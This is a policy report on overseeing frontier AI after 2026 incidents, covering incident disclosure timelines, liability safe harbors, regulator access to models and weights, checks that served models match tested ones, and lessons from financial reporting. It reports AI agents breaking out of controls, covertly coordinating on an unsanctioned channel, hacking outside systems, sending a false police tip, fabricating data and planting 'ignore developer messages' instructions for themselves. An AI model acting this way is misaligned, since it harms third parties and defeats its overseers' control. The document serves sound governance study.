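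OpenAI published a technical report and allowed METR, a non-profit evaluator, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

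California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. The wording of SB 53 probably explains why. No account describes deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage. The law's fourth category of reportable incident comes closest, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls. To apply it, officials would have had to find that the agents deceived OpenAI, that the test was not designed to provoke such behavior, and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

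OpenAI notified EU authorities, although it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue the breach may fall outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance says such incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

The AI Office then considered the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarizes. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Officials also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any EU-based organizations.

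The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December, although some accounts call this an investigation. A spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The companies could argue that the AI Act exempts research and that the incidents happened during testing. The Commission could reply that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act applies to internal research.

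The AI Office at least had the power to demand answers when the first account was inadequate. But European law does not require an independent investigation after an incident, and METR could investigate only because OpenAI agreed. GovAI points out that the law also does not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### How long disclosure took

Five cases from 2026 show where the delays occur. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

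| Case | Event | Company detected it | Told government | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | July | By 21 July, from Hugging Face | Told EU authorities; date unknown | By 21 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | By 24 September |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | By about July | By about July | Unknown | September |
| Anthropic model, visa forms | May and August | By early October | By early October | Early October |
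| Anthropic model, Philadelphia police tip | July | Late September | Early October | Early October |

The Google dates are approximate. Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. The Indian Express reported this in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Fischer and Presta say Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

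The Medicare case is the best documented, because Australia's government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

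OpenAI found the breach only when it looked back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September. In the email, OpenAI explained how the agent had made the server carry out instructions and said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

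OpenAI sent the email to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), citing the Guardian.

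Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, but the Australian government then took nine more days to inform its own senior officials.

The legal deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they would have affected only the second part and would not have sped up detection. If the breach had qualified, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, the Code's five-day rule by 17 August, and SB 53 by 27 August. The reports would have gone to US state officials or EU officials, and those rules would not have required the company to tell the Australian government.

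The Philadelphia case had a different weakness, which was slow detection. An Anthropic model sent the police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic took about two months to notice, then told the department within days or weeks. A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference, but better monitoring would have helped. In the visa case, Anthropic might have prevented the August applications if it had noticed the May ones at once.

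An incident report should state separately when the event happened, when the company detected it, and when the company told the affected organization. The report should go to an office whose staff read reports around the clock and must forward them to everyone responsible.

### OpenAI's own deadlines

OpenAI introduced its own disclosure rules in September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag suspected misalignment, and safety staff assign the case to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if others overrule their request to disclose a case.

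The framework can reveal events that no law covers. In one of the six cases OpenAI published with it, an unreleased model wrote summaries of its work that it would later read, and included instructions to ignore developer messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another case, a model searched public code for exposed access keys and then invented earnings data when it could not find what the user wanted.

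But the fixed deadlines apply to the simpler cases. Complex incidents that involve third parties will generally go on the slowest track, even though an outsider may urgently need to repair a system. OpenAI can issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can also delay details for legal or security reasons. It did not include the Medicare breach in the six cases it published on 16 September, although its security team had known about the breach for more than a month.

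OpenAI apologized for its response to the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had planned to give the affected agencies a detailed account after finishing its investigation, and now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule could prevent this kind of delay by requiring a short first notice, even if incomplete, and a fuller report later.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

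According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, from AI companies' voluntary disclosures, from the companies that agents had breached, and from government evaluators. Mandatory reports brought none of them to light. GovAI recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
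3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. pilot safe harbors, which would shield companies that report early and candidly from some legal consequences;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

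The 2026 cases support the second recommendation most strongly. All five in the table happened during tests or other internal work, where Kwon and Casper had found gaps in the rules. Data retention also matters, because OpenAI could not have found the June breach in August if it had deleted its logs in July.

Near misses are harder to handle because there may be so many. If one agent run in 10 million produced a near miss, a billion runs would produce 100, which officials could read. At one in 100,000, there would be 10,000, and important reports could get lost. An authority could require immediate notice only for near misses in which an agent reaches an outside system or defeats a major control. Companies could report the rest each quarter, grouped by the control that nearly failed.

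### Whether candid reports create liability

Companies have good reason to be cautious about what they write in incident reports. A useful report sets out what failed, when the company found out, and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts.

The problem is worse for AI agents because the law is unsettled. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, and Fischer and Presta note that no person clearly fits that description when an agent acts on its own. Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could instead argue that the company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. A company's report that its engineers had seen agents contacting one another weeks before an attack would help prosecutors prove this.

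Safe harbors are meant to remove this disincentive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, would protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers in a voluntary scheme pay a kind of bond in advance, which they would get back in stages if they took part in good faith.

The proper scope of a safe harbor is disputed. If it removed all liability, a developer could escape the consequences of a careless test by reporting it promptly, and a victim such as Hugging Face would have no remedy. A narrower rule could keep the report out of court but let plaintiffs prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. It could apply only to companies that met the deadline and preserved their evidence, and exclude those that knowingly left a dangerous fault in place. That would encourage candid reporting with less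 harm to victims, though lawyers would still worry that a report showed opponents where to look for evidence.

The Super Intelligence Force seemed to offer something similar in November, when it urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on the website of the software company Emergent, presents this as relief for AI companies.

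Other accounts suggest that the liability protection is mainly for victims of attacks. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) reports that a CSIS newsletter describes limits on liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks and stronger protection for operators of critical infrastructure. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) also mentions infrastructure providers, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) specifies banking, energy and emergency services. A power company attacked by an agent would therefore be covered if agencies followed the advice. The agent's developer might ask for the same treatment, since the phrase about voluntary reporting is broad, but could not count on getting it.

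The advice also does not protect developers from private lawsuits, state prosecutors or foreign governments. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal law underpinning the sharing of cyber-threat information was due to expire in December. Developers would need a statute to be confident that a candid report would not be used against them.

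Encouraging victims to report is still worthwhile, because it gives the authority a second source. Hugging Face knew about the July breach before OpenAI did.

### Why counts of reports are not rates

California's emergency office must publish anonymized summaries of the incident reports it receives each year from 2027. It would be natural to compare the totals from one year to the next, or between companies, but they could be badly misleading. The number of reports depends on how hard a company looks and how readily it reports:

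reports = incidents × share detected × share of detected incidents reported

Suppose two hypothetical developers report everything they detect:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Control incidents | 100 | 40 |
| Share detected | 20% | 80% |
| Reports | 20 | 32 |
| Incidents per million runs | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Developer B has fewer incidents than Developer A but sends more reports, because it detects most of its incidents. However, its agents cause four times as many incidents per run. A regulator could not infer either fact from the number of reports. If Developer A improved its monitoring and detected 60% of its incidents, its reports would triple without any change in its agents' behavior.

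Dates can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face breach found older incidents, so a chart by date of discovery would show a jump in August even though some of those incidents happened in earlier months. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. The visa forms could be one incident or 20, and the Gemini case could be one or three.

Companies should report their total number of agent runs, so that officials can calculate incident rates, and describe any change in monitoring. The share of incidents that a company detects is harder to establish. If outsiders independently find 10 incidents and the company had already found 4 of them, its detection rate is roughly 40%. If the company found 20 incidents in all, the true total would be about 50. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. But outsiders notice only incidents that reach them, so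 officials could learn little from the estimate about incidents that stay inside the company. The estimate would also be very uncertain with such small numbers.

### What a single report can reveal

An incident report can be valuable even if it covers only one case in a billion runs. Usage statistics would average such a case away, and a classifier would catch it only if somebody had thought to look for that behavior. A good report describes the sequence of events, which can suggest the cause and the fix.

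In METR's account of the Hugging Face breach, for example, the agents seemed to be trying to understand the scoring, and they coordinated through a channel nobody had approved. Engineers therefore needed to look at what the evaluation rewarded and how agents could contact one another, as well as how to hide the answers better. OpenAI could have concentrated on hiding the answers if the agents had mainly been trying to steal them.

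In one of OpenAI's six cases from September, models used an internal software repository to pass requests and answers between training runs that should have been separate. Drawing on that report and METR's, a regulator could ask every other provider which shared services its agents can write to and whether anyone reads what they write there.

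## Access to the model and its weights

An incident report is the company's own account of what went wrong, but officials with access to the model can repeat the request that caused the problem and check whether the fix works. Deeper access lets them test more, but it also exposes more of the company's secrets and raises the risk of theft.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers the whole model, including its weights. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as code, training data and the company's own test results.

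A regulator could ask for any of these levels:

| Access | What officials can do | What they can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Send requests as a customer would | How the model and its safeguards behave together |
| Test account with safeguards removed | Send the same requests without refusals or filters | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards |
| Internal signals | Read the probabilities of possible answers, or the model's internal activity | How close the model came to answering differently |
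| Fine-tuning | Train the model a little further on new examples | Abilities that ordinary questions don't bring out |
| Inspection on the company's premises | Run any test on the weights without taking them away | All of the above, and whether the weights match those tested earlier |
| Government-held copy | Run the same tests without the company's help | Little more about the model, but the company can't watch or stop the tests |

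Suppose an official asks the public version of a model for help growing a pathogen, and it refuses. The model may be unable to help, or its safeguards may have blocked an answer. A test account without safeguards would help show which is true. If the model gives expert instructions there, public safety depends on the safeguards, and officials should test those hardest.

A model's output probabilities give auditors detail that a single answer can't. A model that refuses a request 99.9% of the time and one that refuses it 60% of the time will often look the same to someone who asks once. With the weights, auditors can also calculate which changes to a prompt would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, whereas a black-box tester has to search by trial and error.

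Auditors don't need their own copy of a model to test it directly. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run whatever they like on a model but cannot copy its weights. This access permits all ten of the direct testing techniques the paper compares, from simple question sets to fine-tuning.

### Whether deeper access finds more

Casper and colleagues base their case on earlier research. Black-box testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, so they tend to miss rare failures such as backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior. They also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

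*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that black-box tests work on any type of model, avoid some of the risks of deeper access and faithfully show how a system behaves in practice. That last advantage is weaker now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal of getting high scores from the automated systems that rate answers during training, even where those systems had known flaws. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The sample is small, and because the successful teams had both the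 weights and the training data, the result doesn't show how much the weights contributed.

Government testers have found serious faults without holding a model's weights. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new vulnerabilities in its ChatGPT agent. Combined with a method for hijacking agents, they let an attacker take over a user's session about half the time. Anthropic gave American and British government testers versions of its models with different levels of protection, and its classifiers' scores. The testers found a general method to bypass the safeguards, and Anthropic redesigned part of its system in response. Both accounts come from the companies, which had agreed to the tests.

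The newest evidence on access to a company's internal documents and data comes from METR, which examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company gave METR a private version of a risk report and extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A test account could not have settled whether they had, because the answer depended on how Anthropic's staff worked.

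### One test or continuing access

American developers work with CAISI to evaluate models before release. Because providers keep changing their models, a monitoring interface would also need test accounts that stay open after release.

Suppose officials send 1,000 attack prompts in January and the safeguards block 950. In June they repeat the test, and the safeguards block 900. A drop that large would very rarely happen by chance with 1,000 prompts, so officials could ask the provider what had changed. They should keep the prompts secret and replace some each time, or the provider could train its filters on them.

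Such tests don't compromise users' privacy, because officials write the prompts themselves. Officials can also use them to test a fix as soon as a company announces it. They could send some of the requests through ordinary accounts to check that the test account behaves like the public service.

### Checking which model is in use

Officials also need to confirm that the service offered to the public runs the model they tested. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a provider might instead run a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a fine-tuned variant or a model from another family. The provider might do this by accident or on purpose, for example to save money.

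The simplest check uses a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Evaluators hash the weights they test, and an inspector later hashes the weights on the provider's servers. Changing even one weight produces a completely different hash. But if a provider compresses the weights to run them more cheaply, the hashes won't match even if the model behaves almost identically. The provider could therefore register a hash for every version it serves, along with the model's standing instructions and filters. Even then, a matching hash doesn't prove that the provider used those weights to answer users' questions.

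Attestation can link the file to a running server. Some processors provide a secure enclave, a protected area whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The process works as follows:

1. The regulator sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old reply.
2. The hardware hashes the software running in the enclave, and that software hashes the weights it has loaded.
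3. The processor signs the hashes and the random number with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The regulator checks the signature and compares the hashes with the registered ones.

Attestation covers only the machines that take part. A provider could send some of its traffic to other machines unless every answer carried a signature from an attested one. The provider or host also has physical control of the hardware, which makes tampering easier. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation.

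A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype in which a provider commits to one model and then proves that each answer came from it. Evaluators would have to confirm that the committed model was the one they had tested. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times, which is far too much to use the method for every conversation.

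But a regulator would need only a few proofs. It could send requests from ordinary accounts and ask for proofs after receiving the answers. If the provider had used a different model for 10% of traffic, 29 randomly timed requests would have a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. Proving 29 answers would take about as much computing as generating 2,000 to 2,800 ordinary ones, which is trivial for a large provider. However, the provider would have to keep enough information to prove any answer later, and FlashProve is still a prototype.

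### A statistical check, step by step

Statistical checks use only the text of a model's answers, so the provider needs no special hardware. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed to catch hosts that quietly send some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor needs a copy of the model the host claims to run.

1. **Collect answers.** The auditor sends the host 200 ordinary prompts and keeps one answer to each.
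2. **Score them.** The auditor's copy reads each answer and calculates how surprising each token (a word or part of a word) is. The surprise s is −log p, where p is the probability the copy gave that token. The auditor subtracts H, the average surprise the copy would expect at that point, adds up the differences and divides by their standard deviation:

   z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the surprise at each token. If an answer's total surprise is 24 units above the total predicted from the copy and the standard deviation is 6, z is 4. Honest hosts use different settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, and these shift all the answers together. To adjust for this, the auditor tries temperatures from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeps the one at which the 200 scores add up to nearly zero. The auditor then counts the answers whose z is still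 above 3 and flags the host if there are too many.

To set the limit on outliers, the auditor generates honest answers under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the number of outliers that only about 5% of honest audits exceed. The limit is the largest of these numbers, and it ranged from 5 to 8 outliers in 200 answers.

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that appeared to be honest, running models called Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false-alarm rate for any service was 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the claimed one. The table shows how often an audit of 200 requests caught a host that replaced 10% of Qwen's answers:

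| Model used instead | Caught on short answers | Caught on long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Qwen release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Previous Qwen release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Smaller Qwen model | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek model | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor, so a regulator could run one every week. At the highest false-alarm rate, weekly audits would have a 98% chance of wrongly flagging an honest service at least once a year, so the regulator should repeat a failed audit before accusing anyone. If the audits were independent, an honest service would fail both in about one of every 200 pairs at that rate.

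The missed substitutions in the table matter more to a regulator than to a customer. Customers mostly want to avoid paying for a much worse model, and the method detects those well. But a regulator also needs to know when a provider replaces the assessed model with a closely related one, which may have different safeguards. On long answers, the method detected the previous release from the developer's platform at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers replaced. On short answers, it also failed to detect versions with heavily compressed weights.

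Changes other than substituting the model also cause failed audits. One service that openly added its own instructions to the model failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. A regulator might want to know about added instructions, but a failed audit doesn't show whether the cause was added instructions or a different model. Testing with 200 ordinary prompts also wouldn't reveal a model altered to misbehave only after a rare trigger.

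The need for a local copy is a bigger obstacle with closed models. Some services reveal the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, but when Mei and colleagues used only those, detection of the outside host's substitution on long answers fell from 69% to 8%. For a closed model, someone with access to the full weights, perhaps an evaluator working on the provider's premises, would have to do the scoring.

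Results also depend heavily on how researchers set up a test. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested their method on compressed, fine-tuned and fully replaced models and presented it as practical for real services. When Mei and colleagues adapted it to allow for many honest configurations, it never detected the 10% substitution in their main comparison. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that output-only checks are often weak against realistic substitution. A passed audit is therefore useful evidence against a crude swap, but much weaker evidence that the model is unchanged.

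### What the law allows

The European Commission has been able to enforce two relevant articles of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Article 91 lets it demand the documents that the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to judge whether the provider complies. The Commission must state the purpose of its request and set a deadline. A provider that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine.

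Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself to judge compliance when the information from an Article 91 request is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the work. The Commission can ask for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

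Article 92 doesn't mention weights. Its phrase about technical means could plausibly cover fine-tuning or an inspection on the company's premises, but a provider might dispute that. The article also gives access for a particular evaluation, so it doesn't clearly entitle the AI Office to a permanent test account. If officials find OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about this year's breakouts insufficient, they could use Article 92 to test the models.

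*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) explains that the White House's executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary review before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled a framework in August for voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities. The White House had not published the framework by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not see what access it gave the testers.

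In June, OpenAI proposed a compulsory evaluation by CAISSI. Khan points out that the agency could not block a release under this plan, and that a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on CAISSI's staffing. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

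### Whether a government should hold the weights

A government with its own copy of a model could test it without telling the company what it was looking for. It would still have the evidence if the company deleted the model after an accident or went out of business. It could also run checks like *API-TAIL*. Khan notes that the government lacks the model access, methods and specialist staff that frontier evaluations need, and a copy would supply only the access.

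The risk of theft is the most serious objection to a government store of model weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls weights valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. If each store had a 2% chance of theft in a year, a second independent store would raise the total risk to about 4%. A government store with several companies' models would be a more valuable target than any one company's, and nobody can recall stolen weights.

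Outside testers attract attackers too. METR disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys in 2026 and that attackers later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The stolen key gave access to models already available to the public, and a company can cancel a key.

A government could also misuse its copy. Officials could train away the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or hacking, and the provider would have no logs of what they did. A law could forbid this, but outsiders would struggle to detect violations.

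Running the copy would also be expensive. A hypothetical model with 2 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 11 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each to load. The government would need a new copy after every update. Without the provider's filters, instructions and tools, officials would be testing a different system from the one the public uses.

The provider could meet the need for evidence by keeping an encrypted copy of each released version, while the regulator kept a hash of that copy. After an accident, a judge could order the provider to decrypt it. For secret tests, officials could run encrypted prompts in a secure enclave on the provider's premises. The provider would not see the prompts and the officials could not take the weights, although the hardware attacks described above would threaten both protections.

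### Auditors inside the company

Another substitute is to put the evaluators in the company's offices. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with continuing access like that of employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how the company trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

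Anthropic has begun to do this voluntarily. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. This is much more access than METR had for a 2025 review, when it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. People who work in the office can notice things that nobody thought to document, and can ask about them the same day.

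Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic chose its evaluators, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement. Anthropic can also require them to remove sensitive findings from what they publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted.

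That may be a fair compromise for the public, but a regulator should receive the full version. Khan recommends that companies confidentially file unredacted copies of their safety reports with a regulator, and that someone settle disputes over redactions. The same rule would suit evaluators' reports. Khan also suggests that government assessors could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new private industry, because there are only about five leading developers. A law could let the regulator appoint the evaluators and charge the companies for them, so that no company could dismiss an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

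### Which questions need the weights

A model's weights do not record who uses the model, what they use it for, or how often people misuse it. To find out, a regulator needs the provider's and host's logs.

Officials can judge most safeguards with the classifiers' scores and two test accounts, one with the safeguards on and one with them off. They need to be able to fine-tune a model to find out how easily someone who stole it could remove its safeguards, or whether it has an ability that ordinary tests miss. The provider can offer fine-tuning on its own servers.

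Checking that the public is using the assessed model is the only check that depends directly on the weights, because someone has to hash them or run them for comparison. An inspector or embedded evaluator can do both on the company's premises. A regulator should therefore ask for registered hashes, permanent test accounts and a right of inspection, but not for a copy of the weights.

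## What financial reporting shows

Financial regulators have run standing reporting channels for decades. Their experience shows what such channels cost, how often the reported data are wrong, and how firms distort the data.

### Bank returns

US banks with federal deposit insurance file a quarterly Call Report on their assets, debts and income. But a bank that relies on short-term funding can run out of cash within days. The largest banks therefore also send the Federal Reserve a liquidity report, FR 2052a, which shows how much cash they expect to receive and pay out, and when. The form had 115 product types and 75 maturity periods, according to *Data to be reported with the FR 2052a* (2021), a blog post by the consultancy Perficient. A bank has to split its deposits by type and by how soon customers could withdraw them.

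The Federal Reserve (2025) estimates that 18 institutions file the form every business day and spend 221 hours on each report, while 23 file monthly and spend 121 hours. That comes to just over a million hours a year, or about 500 full-time jobs. The daily filers account for 97% of those hours. Each spends about 38 times as many hours a year on the form as a monthly filer, mainly because it files 250 reports instead of 12.

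The Federal Reserve keeps individual banks' data confidential, according to its *FR 2052a* page, so outsiders can't count the problems the reports have revealed. The Federal Reserve can also make monthly filers report more often in times of stress, and the consultancy EY notes that regulators asked for more frequent data during the pandemic. In March 2023, however, customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and even a daily report would have shown those withdrawals only after the money had gone.

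British supervisors have found the standing returns that banks file less useful in a crisis than in normal times. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Future banking data* (2026) explains that every crisis is different and often involves something the returns don't cover. In past crises, officials relied more on figures that banks already produced for their own managers, which arrived quickly but were harder to compare between banks. An AI regulator would similarly need the right to see the internal figures a company uses to run its safeguards.

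Regulatory returns are easier to add than to remove. *From data reporting to data-sharing* (Crisanto, Kienecker and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, cites an estimate that regulatory reporting costs UK banks £2–4.5 billion a year. When the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed deleting some of its reporting templates, it expected to save banks about £26 million a year, according to Retail Banker International. That is about 1% of the estimated total cost.

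### Two reports of every trade

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed to make the derivatives market more transparent. EU law requires both parties to a derivatives contract to report it by the next business day to a trade repository, a company that stores the reports and passes them to the authorities.

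Suppose a bank and a pension fund agree a contract on €100 million. Each sends a report with the same identification code, which the repository's software uses to pair the reports and compare them field by field. If the bank reports €100 million and the fund €10 million, the software can detect that at least one of them is wrong without knowing the true figure, but it can't identify which party made the mistake. The check doesn't work if the fund has delegated its reporting to the bank, as the rules allow, because both reports then come from the same source.

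Only 40% of reported swaps matched properly in the first official figure after reporting began in 2014, according to FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*. A decade later the reports still had serious gaps, though they have since improved. The table is based on the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which oversees the repositories.

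| Problem | Share of records in mid-2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching report from the other party | About 30% | 10–12% |
| Valuation out of date | 25% | Below 5% |
| Valuation missing | Peaked above 25% in spring 2025 | About 10% |
| End date blank or abnormal | About 11% | About 2% |

In 2024, national authorities across the EU imposed only one fine for breaches of these reporting duties, of €90,000, so fines can't explain much of the improvement. The authorities and ESMA relied more on contacting the firms with the worst data. They raised 228 problems with 86 firms, and a year later 149 of those problems had shrunk by at least half. ESMA attributes much of the improvement to this follow-up, but a new standard format had taken effect in 2024, and some firms would have corrected their early mistakes anyway.

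Reports on securities financing have been worse. These cover repos, in which a bank sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later, in effect borrowing against it. S&P Global (2025) found that 35% of these reports had no corresponding report from the other party at the end of 2024.

Authorities nevertheless use the derivatives data heavily. During the 2022–2023 energy crisis, national supervisors checked them almost every day. ESMA used them to work out which firms should have to route trades through a clearing house. But having the data does not guarantee that anyone acts in time. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in March 2021, its banks lost more than $10 billion. No supervisor had stopped Archegos from building up its positions, though ESMA staff later traced the build-up using repository data.

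These benefits are expensive for the industry. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) estimates that firms spend €1–4.2 billion a year on the three main EU regimes for reporting transactions. The range is wide because ESMA extrapolated from a small survey. The authorities that answered a separate survey spend about €19 million between them.

A major cause of the cost is that both parties must report, so firms have to investigate every mismatch. ESMA wants a "report once" system, which it thinks would cut firms' annual costs by 22–24%. It argues that reconciling largely duplicate reports adds too little to justify the expense. That may be right for derivatives, now that the data have improved. But if only one party had reported in 2014, nobody would have known that so many reports were unreliable.

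### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators took almost five months to publish a full account because they had to piece together records from many markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responded by ordering exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It tracks every quote, order, route and trade, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Victory for liberty*. Brokers send each day's events to it by the next morning.

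With a complete record, regulators can answer questions that they couldn't answer from a sample. After GameStop's share price rose suddenly in January 2021, SEC staff counted almost 900,000 accounts that had traded the stock on one day, up from fewer than 10,000 at the start of the month.

The cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail soon became a problem. It was projected to exceed $248 million before savings reduced the 2025 forecast to about $196 million, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback*. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said that costs had "ballooned beyond belief." These figures cover the central system but not what brokers spend on preparing their own reports.

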